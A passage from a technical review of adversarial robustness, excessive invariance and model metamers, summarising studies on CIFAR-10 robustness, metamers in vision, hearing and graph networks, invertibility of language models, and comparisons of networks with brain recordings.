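| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 2.99 | 1.353 | 67.3% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.01 | 1.276 | 78.75% |
| Matching activations under random noise | 8.08 | 0.904 | 79.55% |

Adversarial training made the activations far less sensitive overall, but it left each class's activations more spread out relative to the distances between classes. Rajput had predicted this ordering. Adversarial training suppresses the response in the direction of the attack, but it doesn't have to suppress it evenly across the other directions.

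The comparison is weak evidence about sensitivity to the task. Virtual adversarial training, which perturbs an image to change the network's output instead of raising its error on the label, also worsened the layout score. Yet the simple classifier did over 10 points better on the resulting activations than on those from ordinary training. The layout score can therefore get worse while the information about the class becomes easier to use. The Jacobian norm has a different problem, because it depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing every activation by ten would divide the norm by ten and leave the layout score unchanged.

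The order of the first two rows also depends on the test. With random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the images, the adversarially trained network had the better layout, at 1.461 against 1.584. The ordinary network was only about 70% accurate and its figures come from a single training run, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

### Matching the oracle instead of staying constant

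The easiest way to test whether the trade-off is fundamental is to use a task where a formula can serve as the oracle. In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) trained networks to find the position of a cube from a greyscale image of 41 by 41 pixels. The cube can move and rotate with six degrees of freedom, so its images form a six-dimensional surface in a 1,681-dimensional space. The network outputs the coordinates of three corners. For an image off this surface, the oracle's answer is the cube whose image is nearest in Euclidean distance.

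The pixels depend smoothly on the cube's position, so Avrutskiy could calculate how the oracle's answer changes for a small step in any direction. Write g for the gradient of one of the network's outputs and h for the gradient of the oracle's. Near an unaltered image, the two faults correspond to two directions:

d_sens = g − (g·h / h·h) h

d_inv = h − (g·h / g·g) g

A step in the first direction changes only the network's output, and a step in the second changes only the oracle's. If the oracle's output is t and the network's is t + 4n, their gradients with respect to (t, n) are h = (1, 0) and g = (1, 4). The first direction is (0, 4), which changes only the nuisance. The second is about (0.94, −0.24), where the drop in n cancels the effect of the rise in t on the network's output. When g equals h, both directions vanish, so a network can be robust to the nuisance without losing sensitivity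 to the task.

One common method of robust training adds random noise to an image while keeping the target the same, which teaches the network not to respond to the noise at all. But a random pattern usually has a small component that looks like a movement of the cube, and the oracle does respond to that component. Avrutskiy trained networks of four million weights with increasing amounts of noise. Their vulnerability to sensitivity attacks kept falling, but once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1, invariance attacks became more damaging than sensitivity attacks and the worst-case vulnerability began to rise. Directly penalising the network's derivatives led to the same turning point. This is the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues reported, here found in a task with no photographs or human labels.

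He then trained the network's derivatives to match the oracle's along random directions instead of pushing them towards zero. He measured vulnerability as how fast the relative error grows per unit of distance in the worst direction. For a network with four million weights, the best result with noise was about 17%, and matching derivatives lowered it to 14.0%. A network with 20 million weights, trained for longer, reached 7.9%.

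| Weights, derivative training | Sensitivity attack | Invariance attack | Error on unaltered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 23.4% | 18.2% | 3.69% |
| 4 million | 14.0% | 12.4% | 0.77% |
| 20 million | 7.9% | 7.5% | 0.46% |

Both vulnerabilities fell together as the networks grew. Avrutskiy claims that his method eliminates any trade-off, so that only the network's capacity limits accuracy and robustness. The figures support this for the two kinds of attack, but less well for accuracy. He notes that a single network still has to trade accuracy against robustness. One extra pass without the robust part of the loss made each network three to four times as accurate on unaltered images, but slightly less robust. An ordinary network with four million weights had an error of 0.43%, lower than any in the table.

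The method needs derivatives that nobody can calculate for photographs, where the oracle is human judgement and the answer is a label. Avrutskiy also defines his oracle by Euclidean distance, so in his task the norm helps determine the correct answer instead of serving as a proxy for it. His result is evidence that the conflict comes from requiring a constant answer rather than from robustness itself, but it doesn't show how to avoid the conflict in tasks without a computable oracle.

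### How robust CIFAR-10 networks are now

The strongest networks for photographs are still far from the robustness reached on MNIST. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. It correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The leaderboard is changing slowly. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models for this setting, all published between 2018 and 2024.

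More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data, and fitted curves to the results that level off near 90%. They estimate that even with unlimited data, matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used.

That ceiling may come partly from the test itself. Under AutoAttack, their network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the altered versions. The three people averaged about 64% correct, and each did at least 21% worse than on the originals. The researchers counted an altered image as valid if two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high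 confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

Perturbations of the standard size, which Addepalli and colleagues treat as harmless, changed what people saw in about 7% of the test set when the attack targeted a very robust network. For 39% of these invalid images, about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same new label. The rest were too ambiguous to label. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

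The raters were not independent of the project. The 90% figure for human accuracy also assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, but nobody checked this. The attacks were designed to fool this particular network, so another network's failures would include different images.

On the 280 images where people and the network agreed, the network changed its answer when the picture changed. The benchmark counts these answers as errors because it keeps the original labels, but they are not cases of excessive invariance. To score 100% on the benchmark, a network would have to keep giving the original label to images that people now label differently.

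Nobody searched these balls for images whose correct label had changed while the network's prediction had not, as Tramèr and colleagues did for MNIST, so the study can't show how excessively invariant the best CIFAR-10 networks are. The conflict should be more severe at larger limits. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10. But networks have little robustness to changes of that size. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the accuracy of a small adversarially trained network under AutoAttack fell from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Guessing would give 10%.

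## What inputs with matching activations reveal, layer by layer

Jacobsen and colleagues made their logit metamers by running an invertible network backwards, which most networks don't allow. But for almost any layer of almost any network, an optimiser can search for a model metamer, an input that produces nearly the same activations at that layer as a natural input. If people can't recognise what a metamer shows, the activations at that layer have lost a distinction that people rely on.

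### From noise to a matching input

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied this test to networks for vision and for hearing. For vision, they chose a photograph and a layer, and recorded the layer's activations, A. They then took an image of faint random noise around mid-grey and changed its pixels by gradient descent to reduce

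‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A′ stands for the activations of the changing image. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout the 24,000 steps.

As with pre-images, two inputs that have the same activations at one layer also have the same activations at every later layer and the same output, though their activations at earlier layers may differ. An input's set of metamers therefore stays the same or grows with depth.

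The optimiser never matches the activations exactly, so each metamer had to pass two checks. On three measures, its activations had to be closer to the original's than expected by chance, as estimated from a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to give the metamer and the original the same label.

People then classified the metamers. The researchers didn't ask them whether a metamer looked identical to its original, because people can easily tell two photographs of dogs apart, and a network doesn't need to do that to recognise dogs.

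Activations can also match because two changes cancel, as may have happened in the images between the goose and the terrier. An unrecognisable metamer therefore shows that a layer fails to separate two inputs, but the layer may still respond to the object in either of them.

### What people could recognise

Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as dog, chair and truck. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. In the hearing task, participants listened to two seconds of speech and chose the middle word from a list of 793, typing their answer. The accuracies below for natural stimuli come from earlier laboratory tests of the same tasks, and online participants did about as well or better.

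| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 16 | 793 |
| Correct by guessing | 6.25% | 0.13% |
| People's accuracy on natural inputs | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| People's accuracy on late-layer metamers | Near guessing at the last layers | Much lower than for early layers |

The vision result held for all ten networks in the main tests, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs. People recognized fewer metamers from deeper layers, and many from late layers looked like static, although the networks still classified them correctly. People's mistakes on the late metamers had no reliable pattern, which suggests that they were guessing. The two hearing networks gave a similar result, and their late metamers sounded like noise.

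People could also hardly recognise the late metamers of four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar activations to different crops of the same image. Labels are therefore not the cause, and the cross-entropy loss, which Jacobsen and colleagues blamed for part of excessive invariance, can't fully explain why late metamers are so hard to recognise. A preference for texture over shape can't fully explain it either, because networks trained on images with altered textures produced late metamers that were no easier to recognise.

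### Adversarial training and random perturbations

Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in all five vision networks that Feather and colleagues tested, though metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect, so exposure to altered images alone doesn't explain the improvement.

In the hearing networks, the researchers perturbed either the sound wave or the cochleagram, a map of the energy at each frequency over time that imitates the inner ear's output. Perturbing the wave gave a significant improvement in four of five comparisons. Perturbing the cochleagram helped more in both architectures.

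The improvement may be compatible with the MNIST results of Tramèr and colleagues, in which adversarial training made networks more likely to miss a change of digit, because the two tests examine different parts of a pre-image. A metamer search that starts from static finds inputs far from any photograph, while the altered digits lie close to real ones. Adversarial training could remove much of the static from a network's pre-images and still add images that are close to real ones but have a different meaning. Running both tests on the same networks would show whether it does.

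A network's robustness is a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers are. Across 26 vision networks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained networks and the others. In a set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two modified versions of AlexNet were also equally robust, but people recognised far more metamers from one than from the other. The network with more recognisable metamers smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from appearing as coarse ones. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. Most of the first network's advantage was at intermediate layers, and recognition hardly improved at the last layers. How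 well a network predicted recorded brain responses also did not reliably indicate how recognisable its metamers were, since none of those correlations were significant after correction for multiple tests.

### What the task demands and what one network happens to ignore

Any network that recognises dogs well should treat many poses and kinds of lighting alike, because the task requires these invariances. Other invariances are idiosyncratic, meaning they come from one network's particular weights and other networks don't share them.

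To tell the two apart, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the others. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 or from self-supervised networks, but did better on metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of vision networks and 144 layers of hearing networks, people were also much more likely to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised.

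Many of the invariances must be idiosyncratic, because other good networks would have recognised the late-layer metamers if these reflected only what the task demands. Metamers transfer better after adversarial training, which suggests that the training removes some of these idiosyncratic invariances. If it had only replaced them with new ones, other networks would recognise the metamers no better than before.

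People might have idiosyncratic invariances too, and then the static would not be evidence of a difference between brains and networks. Nobody can check this directly, because the search would need access to all of a brain's activations. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and architecture reduce these invariances, so a recognition system doesn't need so many. Their argument makes it plausible that brains have fewer but doesn't establish it.

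A metamer that a trained network fails to recognise can still contain evidence that another network could learn to use. For example, the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on photographs with matched activations learned to classify ordinary photographs.

### Matching several networks at once

If idiosyncratic invariances make metamers unrecognisable, an input that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. In the two-coordinate task, suppose one network computes t + 4n and a second computes t − 4n. Both scores are 1 at (1, 0) and at no other point, so a change in n can no longer compensate for a change in t. But if the second network also computed t + 4n, matching it would add no constraint, because the method can only remove invariances that the networks don't share.

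In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated metamers by taking ten optimisation steps on one network, ten on the next, and so on in rotation. The sets of networks included four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and adversarially trained versions of both kinds. The researchers matched activations at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, and measured how often about 25 networks outside the set gave the metamers the expected label.

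On average, this happened for 47.7% of metamers from the early layers, 54.7% from the middle ones and 41.9% from the late ones. In most previous experiments, the figure for late layers was below 20%. Results varied widely across the judging networks, with standard deviations of 22 to 25 percentage points. In a separate test, the researchers drew 100 random sets of two to ten networks, mixing standard and adversarially trained ones. Middle-layer metamers from these sets reached 75.1%, though the test used only 80 images.

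Transformers were an exception. Sets of standard transformers gave late-layer metamers that neither looked natural nor transferred well. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images, but other networks often failed to recognise them. Lukas and colleagues also say that transformers lowered the scores of the mixed sets. Their figures don't clearly support this, since they show no negative effects and the largest positive effect, 11.8 points, is for an adversarially trained transformer.

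No people judged these metamers. The researchers relied on the finding that recognition by other networks predicts human recognition, but that finding came from metamers made with one network at a time. Nearly all the judging networks were trained on ImageNet, as were the networks in the sets, so they may share invariances that people lack. The transformer images show that how natural an image looks doesn't always match how well other networks recognize it. The higher scores are good evidence that matching several networks removes some idiosyncratic invariances, but weaker evidence that the remaining invariances are the ones needed for the task.

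### Metamers in graph networks

A graph neural network works on a set of linked items, called nodes, and updates each node's activations using those of its neighbours. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations. Each paper's features record which words it contains, and its label is its subject.

In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept a graph's links fixed, replaced its node features with random ones and optimised the new features until the first layer's activations matched the originals. They also showed that a node's d combined features have d − r blind directions, where r is the rank of the Jacobian.

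Six kinds of network, tested on five datasets, gave between 81.7% and 99.9% of nodes the same label as before, although the cosine similarity between the old and new features was only 2.3% to 46.3%. For a simple graph convolutional network on Cora, the figures were 96.4% and 11.4%.

Xu and colleagues combine feature similarity S and label agreement M into a consistency score,

S·M + (1 − S)(1 − M),

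and treat a low score as a sign of excessive invariance. For the Cora example, it is 0.114 × 0.964 + 0.886 × 0.036, or 0.14. The score is low whenever labels stay the same while features change, whether or not the features matter. Two papers on the same subject can have few words in common, and a network that rightly gives them the same label would also score badly. No oracle determined whether the new features still fitted the old labels, so these results show strong invariance but not that it is excessive.

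The score fell further when the researchers matched deeper layers. It rose with wider layers, adversarial training, a smoother activation function and connections that let signals skip layers.

When the search changed the links instead of the features, it found only graphs with almost the same structure as the original for two kinds of network, yet about 20% of labels changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that structural metamers do not exist for these networks. But the search may have missed them, because links are either present or absent, which makes gradient descent difficult.

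The paper's evidence for idiosyncratic invariances in graph networks is weak. The researchers retrained each network on metamers made with the others and tested it on the original data. They describe severe failures, but they report accuracies of 71.1% to 78.4%, compared with 75.8% to 78.4% after training on the original features. Most networks could therefore learn the task nearly as well from another network's metamers, much like the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on matched photographs.

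### Starting from the photograph and asking people

The methods so far find inputs that a network treats alike and then test how people or other networks respond to them. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead use people's responses to decide how far to change an image. Their method, multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration, changes a photograph along directions taken from a network until people notice the difference.

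The directions came from three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. At each layer, the researchers calculated a Gram matrix,

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk,

where F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. The matrix records which filters respond together, regardless of where in the image they do so, and so describes texture more than layout. From the matrices of 1,000 photographs, the researchers extracted statistically independent components and kept the three that explained the most variation at each layer.

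Eight people took part. In each trial, a participant saw the original and an altered image in random order, then saw one of them again and said which one was repeated. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, generating new images during the experiment. The threshold is the size of change at which people answer correctly 70.7% of the time. The table gives thresholds in standard deviations of each component across natural images, for images shown at three distances from where participants were looking.

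| Layer | 4° from the centre of gaze | 8° | 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Intermediate layer | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Final pooling layer | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.191 |

The layers are not directly comparable in these units, because the components explain different shares of the variation at each layer. Kamao and colleagues therefore also measured how much the images themselves had changed, using contrast and three measures of visual similarity. By all four measures, images altered through the first layer had to change more before people noticed. The researchers conclude that the first layer's texture statistics agree with human perception less well than those of later layers.

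This need not contradict the recognisable early-layer metamers of Feather and colleagues, because the two experiments test for different faults. Matching a layer's activations tests for excessive invariance. An early layer preserves most of an image, so an input that matches its activations looks like the original. The same layer can also respond to differences that people don't notice. Stepping along one of its directions always changes its activations, so that experiment is closer to a test for excessive sensitivity.

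The thresholds mark where people begin to see a difference, not where a nuisance change becomes task-relevant. A person can see that a photograph of a dog has a slightly different texture and still call it a dog.

### How much the search determines the result

All four studies depend on an optimiser that stops at an approximate match, and three of them start from random values.

| Study | Starting point | Check on the match |
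|---|---|---|
| Feather and colleagues | Faint noise around mid-grey | Three similarity measures compared with random pairs, and the same label |
| Lukas and colleagues | Faint noise around mid-grey | Spread of distances between activations |
| Xu and colleagues | Random features with the original's mean and spread | Share of labels that stay the same |
| Kamao and colleagues | The photograph itself | Size of the change actually achieved |

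Feather and colleagues found that the remaining mismatch did not predict how recognisable a metamer was, so poor optimisation probably doesn't explain the static. Kamao and colleagues found that their images missed the intended change by less than one step of the adjustment procedure, and they calculated the thresholds from the changes they actually achieved.

The starting point matters more. In a linear layer, gradient descent changes an image only along directions the layer responds to, so the starting noise remains in all the others. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so with a linear layer of 2,048 outputs, the noise would remain unchanged in at least 98.6% of directions. In a deep network, the directions the network doesn't respond to shift as the image changes, but much of the noise could still remain.

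But leftover noise can't be the whole reason people fail to recognise metamers from late layers. Adversarially trained networks with the same architecture gave more recognisable metamers from the same kind of starting image. Feather and colleagues also tried other optimisation settings, and recognition remained poor.

An image prior, a preference for natural-looking images built into the search, can hide the problem. When Feather and colleagues added a penalty on rough images, people recognised more of a standard AlexNet's metamers, but still fewer than those of an adversarially trained network. The penalty also tended to worsen the match between activations. The researchers left such priors out of their main tests because a prior adds information about images that the network may not contain.

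Most late-layer metamers made without a prior lie far from any photograph, where the training data hardly constrain a network. Two networks can respond alike to photographs and differently to these inputs, so we may learn little from them about how a network handles ordinary pictures. Starting from a photograph, as Kamao and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem. The drawback is that their experiment covers only six directions per layer, all chosen with one network.

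A search also finds only some of the inputs that a network treats alike. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly, which could distort comparisons between networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from SnS, a search that doesn't use gradients. For the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, other networks recognised the SnS images far more often than the metamers. The SnS images were also much farther from the original by the paper's distance measures, so the two methods weren't sampling the same set. The static from a late layer is therefore one input that a standard network fails to tell apart from a photograph, but it may not be typical of such inputs.

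## What a network's response proves about what it encodes

Metamers reveal which inputs a layer fails to separate. It is tempting to go further and say what the layer "encodes", but researchers use that word for at least four different claims about a factor, such as the number of legs on an animal:

- The factor is present, so some function of the activations, however complicated, gives its value.
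- It is easy to read out, so a linear probe finds it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that researchers fit to labelled examples.
- It is in use, so the output depends on it.
- The layer organises it as the oracle would, placing inputs closer together when they have the same correct answer than when they have different ones.

### Four claims about one small layer

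Suppose an input has two independent factors, t and n, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is t. A hidden layer has two units, h₁ = t + n and h₂ = n, and the output is h₁ − h₂, which equals t. A linear probe can recover both factors from this layer, but the output depends only on t, because a change in n shifts both units equally and the subtraction cancels it.

This network never makes a mistake, but its hidden layer is not organised as the oracle's would be. Changing t from −1 to +1 moves the activations by a distance of 2, while the same change in n moves them by 2.83. Two inputs with the same answer can therefore be farther apart in the hidden layer than two with different answers.

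A response in the activations shows that the layer separates the original input from the altered one, but not that anyone could recover the factor that changed. If the layer had only the unit h₁, it would still respond to t, but h₁ would be 0 half the time, and t could then have either value. A zero derivative doesn't prove that a factor is absent, either, since a unit that computes t² has zero slope at t = 0 but responds to larger changes in t.

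A response also doesn't show that a factor is easy to read out. In the restaurant reviews with evenly mixed negation, suppose one unit is +1 for a plain verb and −1 for a negated one, and another is +1 for a positive adjective and −1 for a negative one. The sentiment is the product of the two. Every edit that reverses the sentiment changes the value of one of these units, but no linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly.

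It is easier to test whether a network uses a variable n than whether it encodes n. If changing n alone changes the output, the output depends on n at that input. If the output stays the same, it might still depend on n at other inputs.

Researchers can also intervene on the activations directly, but a probe can suggest the wrong change. In the two-unit layer, the probe for n reads only h₂. A real change in n that raises h₂ also raises h₁, so the output stays the same. Raising h₂ alone lowers the output, which wrongly suggests that the network uses n. An intervention has to change the activations the way the factor does, which may not be along the direction of the probe's weights.

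### When the output ignores a factor

A network can encode a factor even if changing that factor never affects the output. The two-unit layer is one example, and the invertible network whose unused variables, z_n, were enough to identify a digit is another. Braun and colleagues built a more extreme example by adding hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights to an MNIST network. These units can respond strongly to anything in the image without changing the output.

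In language models, almost nothing about the input may be missing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that generate text. These models process a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The theorem states that, with probability 1, any two different prompts give different final activations at their last token. It has four conditions:

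- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The activation functions GELU and tanh qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because of its corner at zero.
- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

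In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. They construct weights that give the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first case, so random starting weights have zero probability of making the distance zero. Training could change this only by moving a region of weights with volume into a set without any, and they prove that gradient descent doesn't do this. Because there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs.

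Someone could still create a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input). The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A layer of 4,096 activations stored in 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2^67,900 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must produce the same activations.

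Such collisions seem to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions at any layer they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. This gave 343 billion pairs for the model Gemma3-1B, again with no collisions. Some distances were small, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

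The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers prompts from activations. It starts at the first token and tries candidates until one reproduces the activations at that position, then moves to the next. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per 20-token prompt. The algorithm requires the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work.

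If the theorem applies, every property of a prompt is present in the last token's activations, including whether the prompt has a prime number of letters. This is true even of a network with random weights, so the presence of a property doesn't show that the network has learned anything about it. "Encodes" therefore has to mean more than "is present" if it is to distinguish one property from another.

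Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This is correct under their conditions, but the failure can still show that the factor is hard to read out. Their guarantee of recovery holds only if noise in the activations is less than half the distance between the closest candidates. A factor that moves the activations by only 0.001 is present, but a little noise could hide it. The theorem doesn't contradict the existence of metamers, because it rules out exact matches and metamers are approximate. They leave its extension to vision transformers as an open problem.

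### When two networks behave alike

Two networks might give the same output for every input and still represent those inputs differently. Braun and colleagues analysed this in linear networks with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, so the output responds in the same way to every change in the input. But the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x. An experiment that only alters inputs and records outputs could not distinguish the two networks.

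Braun and colleagues compare representations using the matrix HᵀH, where each column of H holds the hidden activations for one input. Each entry is the dot product of the activations for two inputs, which measures how similarly the network represents them. The matrix stays the same if Q rotates the hidden space, but most other choices of Q change it. In one example, where a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant.

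One paper defines a representation as task-specific if the training data determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which solution the network happens to have. It finds that whether robustness to noise forces a network to have a task-specific representation depends on where the noise enters.

As in a single layer, input noise with variance σ² acts as a penalty on the weights, adding

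½σ²‖W₂W₁‖²

to the average loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This term contains only the product of the weights, so it favours solutions whose overall function is as small as possible, known as least-squares solutions. It puts no further constraint on the hidden layer, which can still be task-agnostic.

Noise in the weights, when suitably scaled, adds a constant and a term proportional to

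‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs. This term includes the hidden activations, W₁X, and the solutions that minimise it all have the same similarity matrix. Robustness to parameter noise therefore selects task-specific representations. It doesn't guarantee robustness to input noise, because the term puts no limit on the network's response to directions that are absent from the training inputs.

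For example, two networks can both output t with different hidden activations. The first has activations (t, n), the second has (t, 0), and both have readout weights (1, 0). Input noise affects their outputs equally, because both compute t. But noise with variance s² on the second readout weight adds s²n² to the first network's average squared error and nothing to the second's. Parameter noise therefore increases the error of a network that represents a factor its output doesn't use.

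Good performance on new data doesn't favour task-specific representations either. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the lowest possible error on a second dataset include task-agnostic ones.

ReLU networks trained on MNIST showed a similar pattern. Adding unused units, duplicating units or rescaling the weights left the network's function unchanged but made test error rise faster when noise was added to the weights, though duplication did less harm. Noise in the inputs affected the modified networks no more than the original. The hidden activations for 1,024 images could also be arranged into a picture of two elephants while keeping the network's answer for every training image. Keeping those answers is a weaker requirement than preserving the whole function.

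This freedom affects common ways of comparing networks. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one linear network's activations from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which kinds of solution they compared, not on whether the two networks computed the same function. They also changed a network's weights gradually without changing its outputs on the task, and a linear decoder trained on the original activations soon failed. A probe result therefore applies to the weights it was measured on, even if another network behaves identically.

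The analysis shows which solutions exist, but not which ones training produces. The original MNIST network, trained from small initial weights, had a task-specific representation. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* reports axes that are consistent across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between individual brains. When two networks have had similar training, the same behaviour may therefore be reasonable evidence that their representations are similar, but it does not prove it.

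### When models predict brain activity equally well

Neuroscientists often compare networks with brains by building encoding models. They run pictures through a fixed network, take the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the brain's measured response to each picture. Many networks predict these responses about equally well. This could be because they all represent pictures as the brain does, or because the models rely on different factors that always occur together in the pictures. Only pictures in which one factor changes alone would distinguish these explanations.

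McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, looked for such differences. They used fMRI scans of four people who each viewed the same 1,000 photographs, and studied three brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. They built encoding models from 14 pre-trained networks and from ResNet-50s with different strengths of adversarial training. They fitted these models on 485 of the photographs and tested them on the other 515. Prediction accuracy hardly differed between architectures, with a variance of 0.001 after scaling.

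They then searched for the perturbation of Euclidean length 5 that most changed a model's predicted response. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that length changes each colour value by about three levels out of 255, and a pilot test suggested that people couldn't see it. Such perturbations greatly changed the predictions of standard models, but shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. The adversarially trained models were much less sensitive. Low sensitivity alone doesn't make a good brain model, since a model that predicted the same response to every picture wouldn't be sensitive to any perturbation.

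McNeal and Ratan Murty therefore also compared the directions to which the models were sensitive. For each model, they calculated the Jacobian of the predicted responses at 50 voxels, the small volumes that make up a brain scan. Its right singular vectors are input directions, ranked by how strongly they change the 50 predictions together. The researchers measured overlap between two models in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

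- The absolute cosine between the two models' most sensitive directions, |vᵢ·vⱼ|.
- The share of one model's most sensitive direction that lies in the other's 50-dimensional sensitive subspace, ‖Pⱼᵀvᵢ‖², where the columns of Pⱼ are the other model's 50 directions.
- The average cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces, which compares all 50 directions at once.

For standard models, the first measure was near zero and the other two were low. The adversarially trained models overlapped more with each other but only modestly with the standard ones. Perturbations made for one standard model also had little effect on the others.

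Two models could overlap far more than chance predicts and still score near zero. The images have 150,528 coordinates, so two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.0026, and a random 50-dimensional subspace contains about 0.03% of a given direction. The standard models evidently don't share most of their sensitive directions, but those directions may still be related.

The greater overlap among adversarially trained models is also hard to attribute to their training alone, because they were all ResNet-50s, while the standard models had many different designs. Comparing them with several standard ResNet-50s trained from different random starting points would show how much of the overlap comes from the shared architecture.

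In another test, McNeal and Ratan Murty increased the perturbations until every model's prediction changed by the same amount. The adversarially trained models needed larger perturbations, and people could interpret them. For example, those for the face region made a picture look either more like a face or less like one. The perturbations made for adversarially trained models also affected other models more than random noise of the same size did, although a fairer comparison would have used equally large perturbations made for a standard model.

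The study included no new brain recordings, so it couldn't show which model's predictions for the altered pictures were right. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) did record responses to altered pictures, in two macaques. They fitted encoding models from a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to recordings from areas that respond to faces. The two models predicted responses to natural images about equally well. They then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, aiming to raise or lower the firing rate by set amounts.

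| Model used to alter the images | First animal: correlation with recorded firing | Second animal: correlation with recorded firing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

These are averages over only five recording sites in each animal, and the experiment compared only two networks. A study of human hearing found a similar result. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) synthesised sounds for which a standard and an adversarially trained network predicted different brain responses. The adversarially trained network was substantially more accurate in every region they tested, a difference that did not appear with natural sounds.

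A network can predict brain responses better without representing everything as people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust networks still make different mistakes from people and may not use human-like features unless researchers explicitly train them to.

### Recognisable features and blind decisions

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had already found that adversarial training makes a network's features easier for people to interpret. They worked mainly with ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes. Write R(x) for the activations just before the logits. Starting from a source image x₁, they searched for a change δ that would match the activations of a target image x₂:

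minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖.

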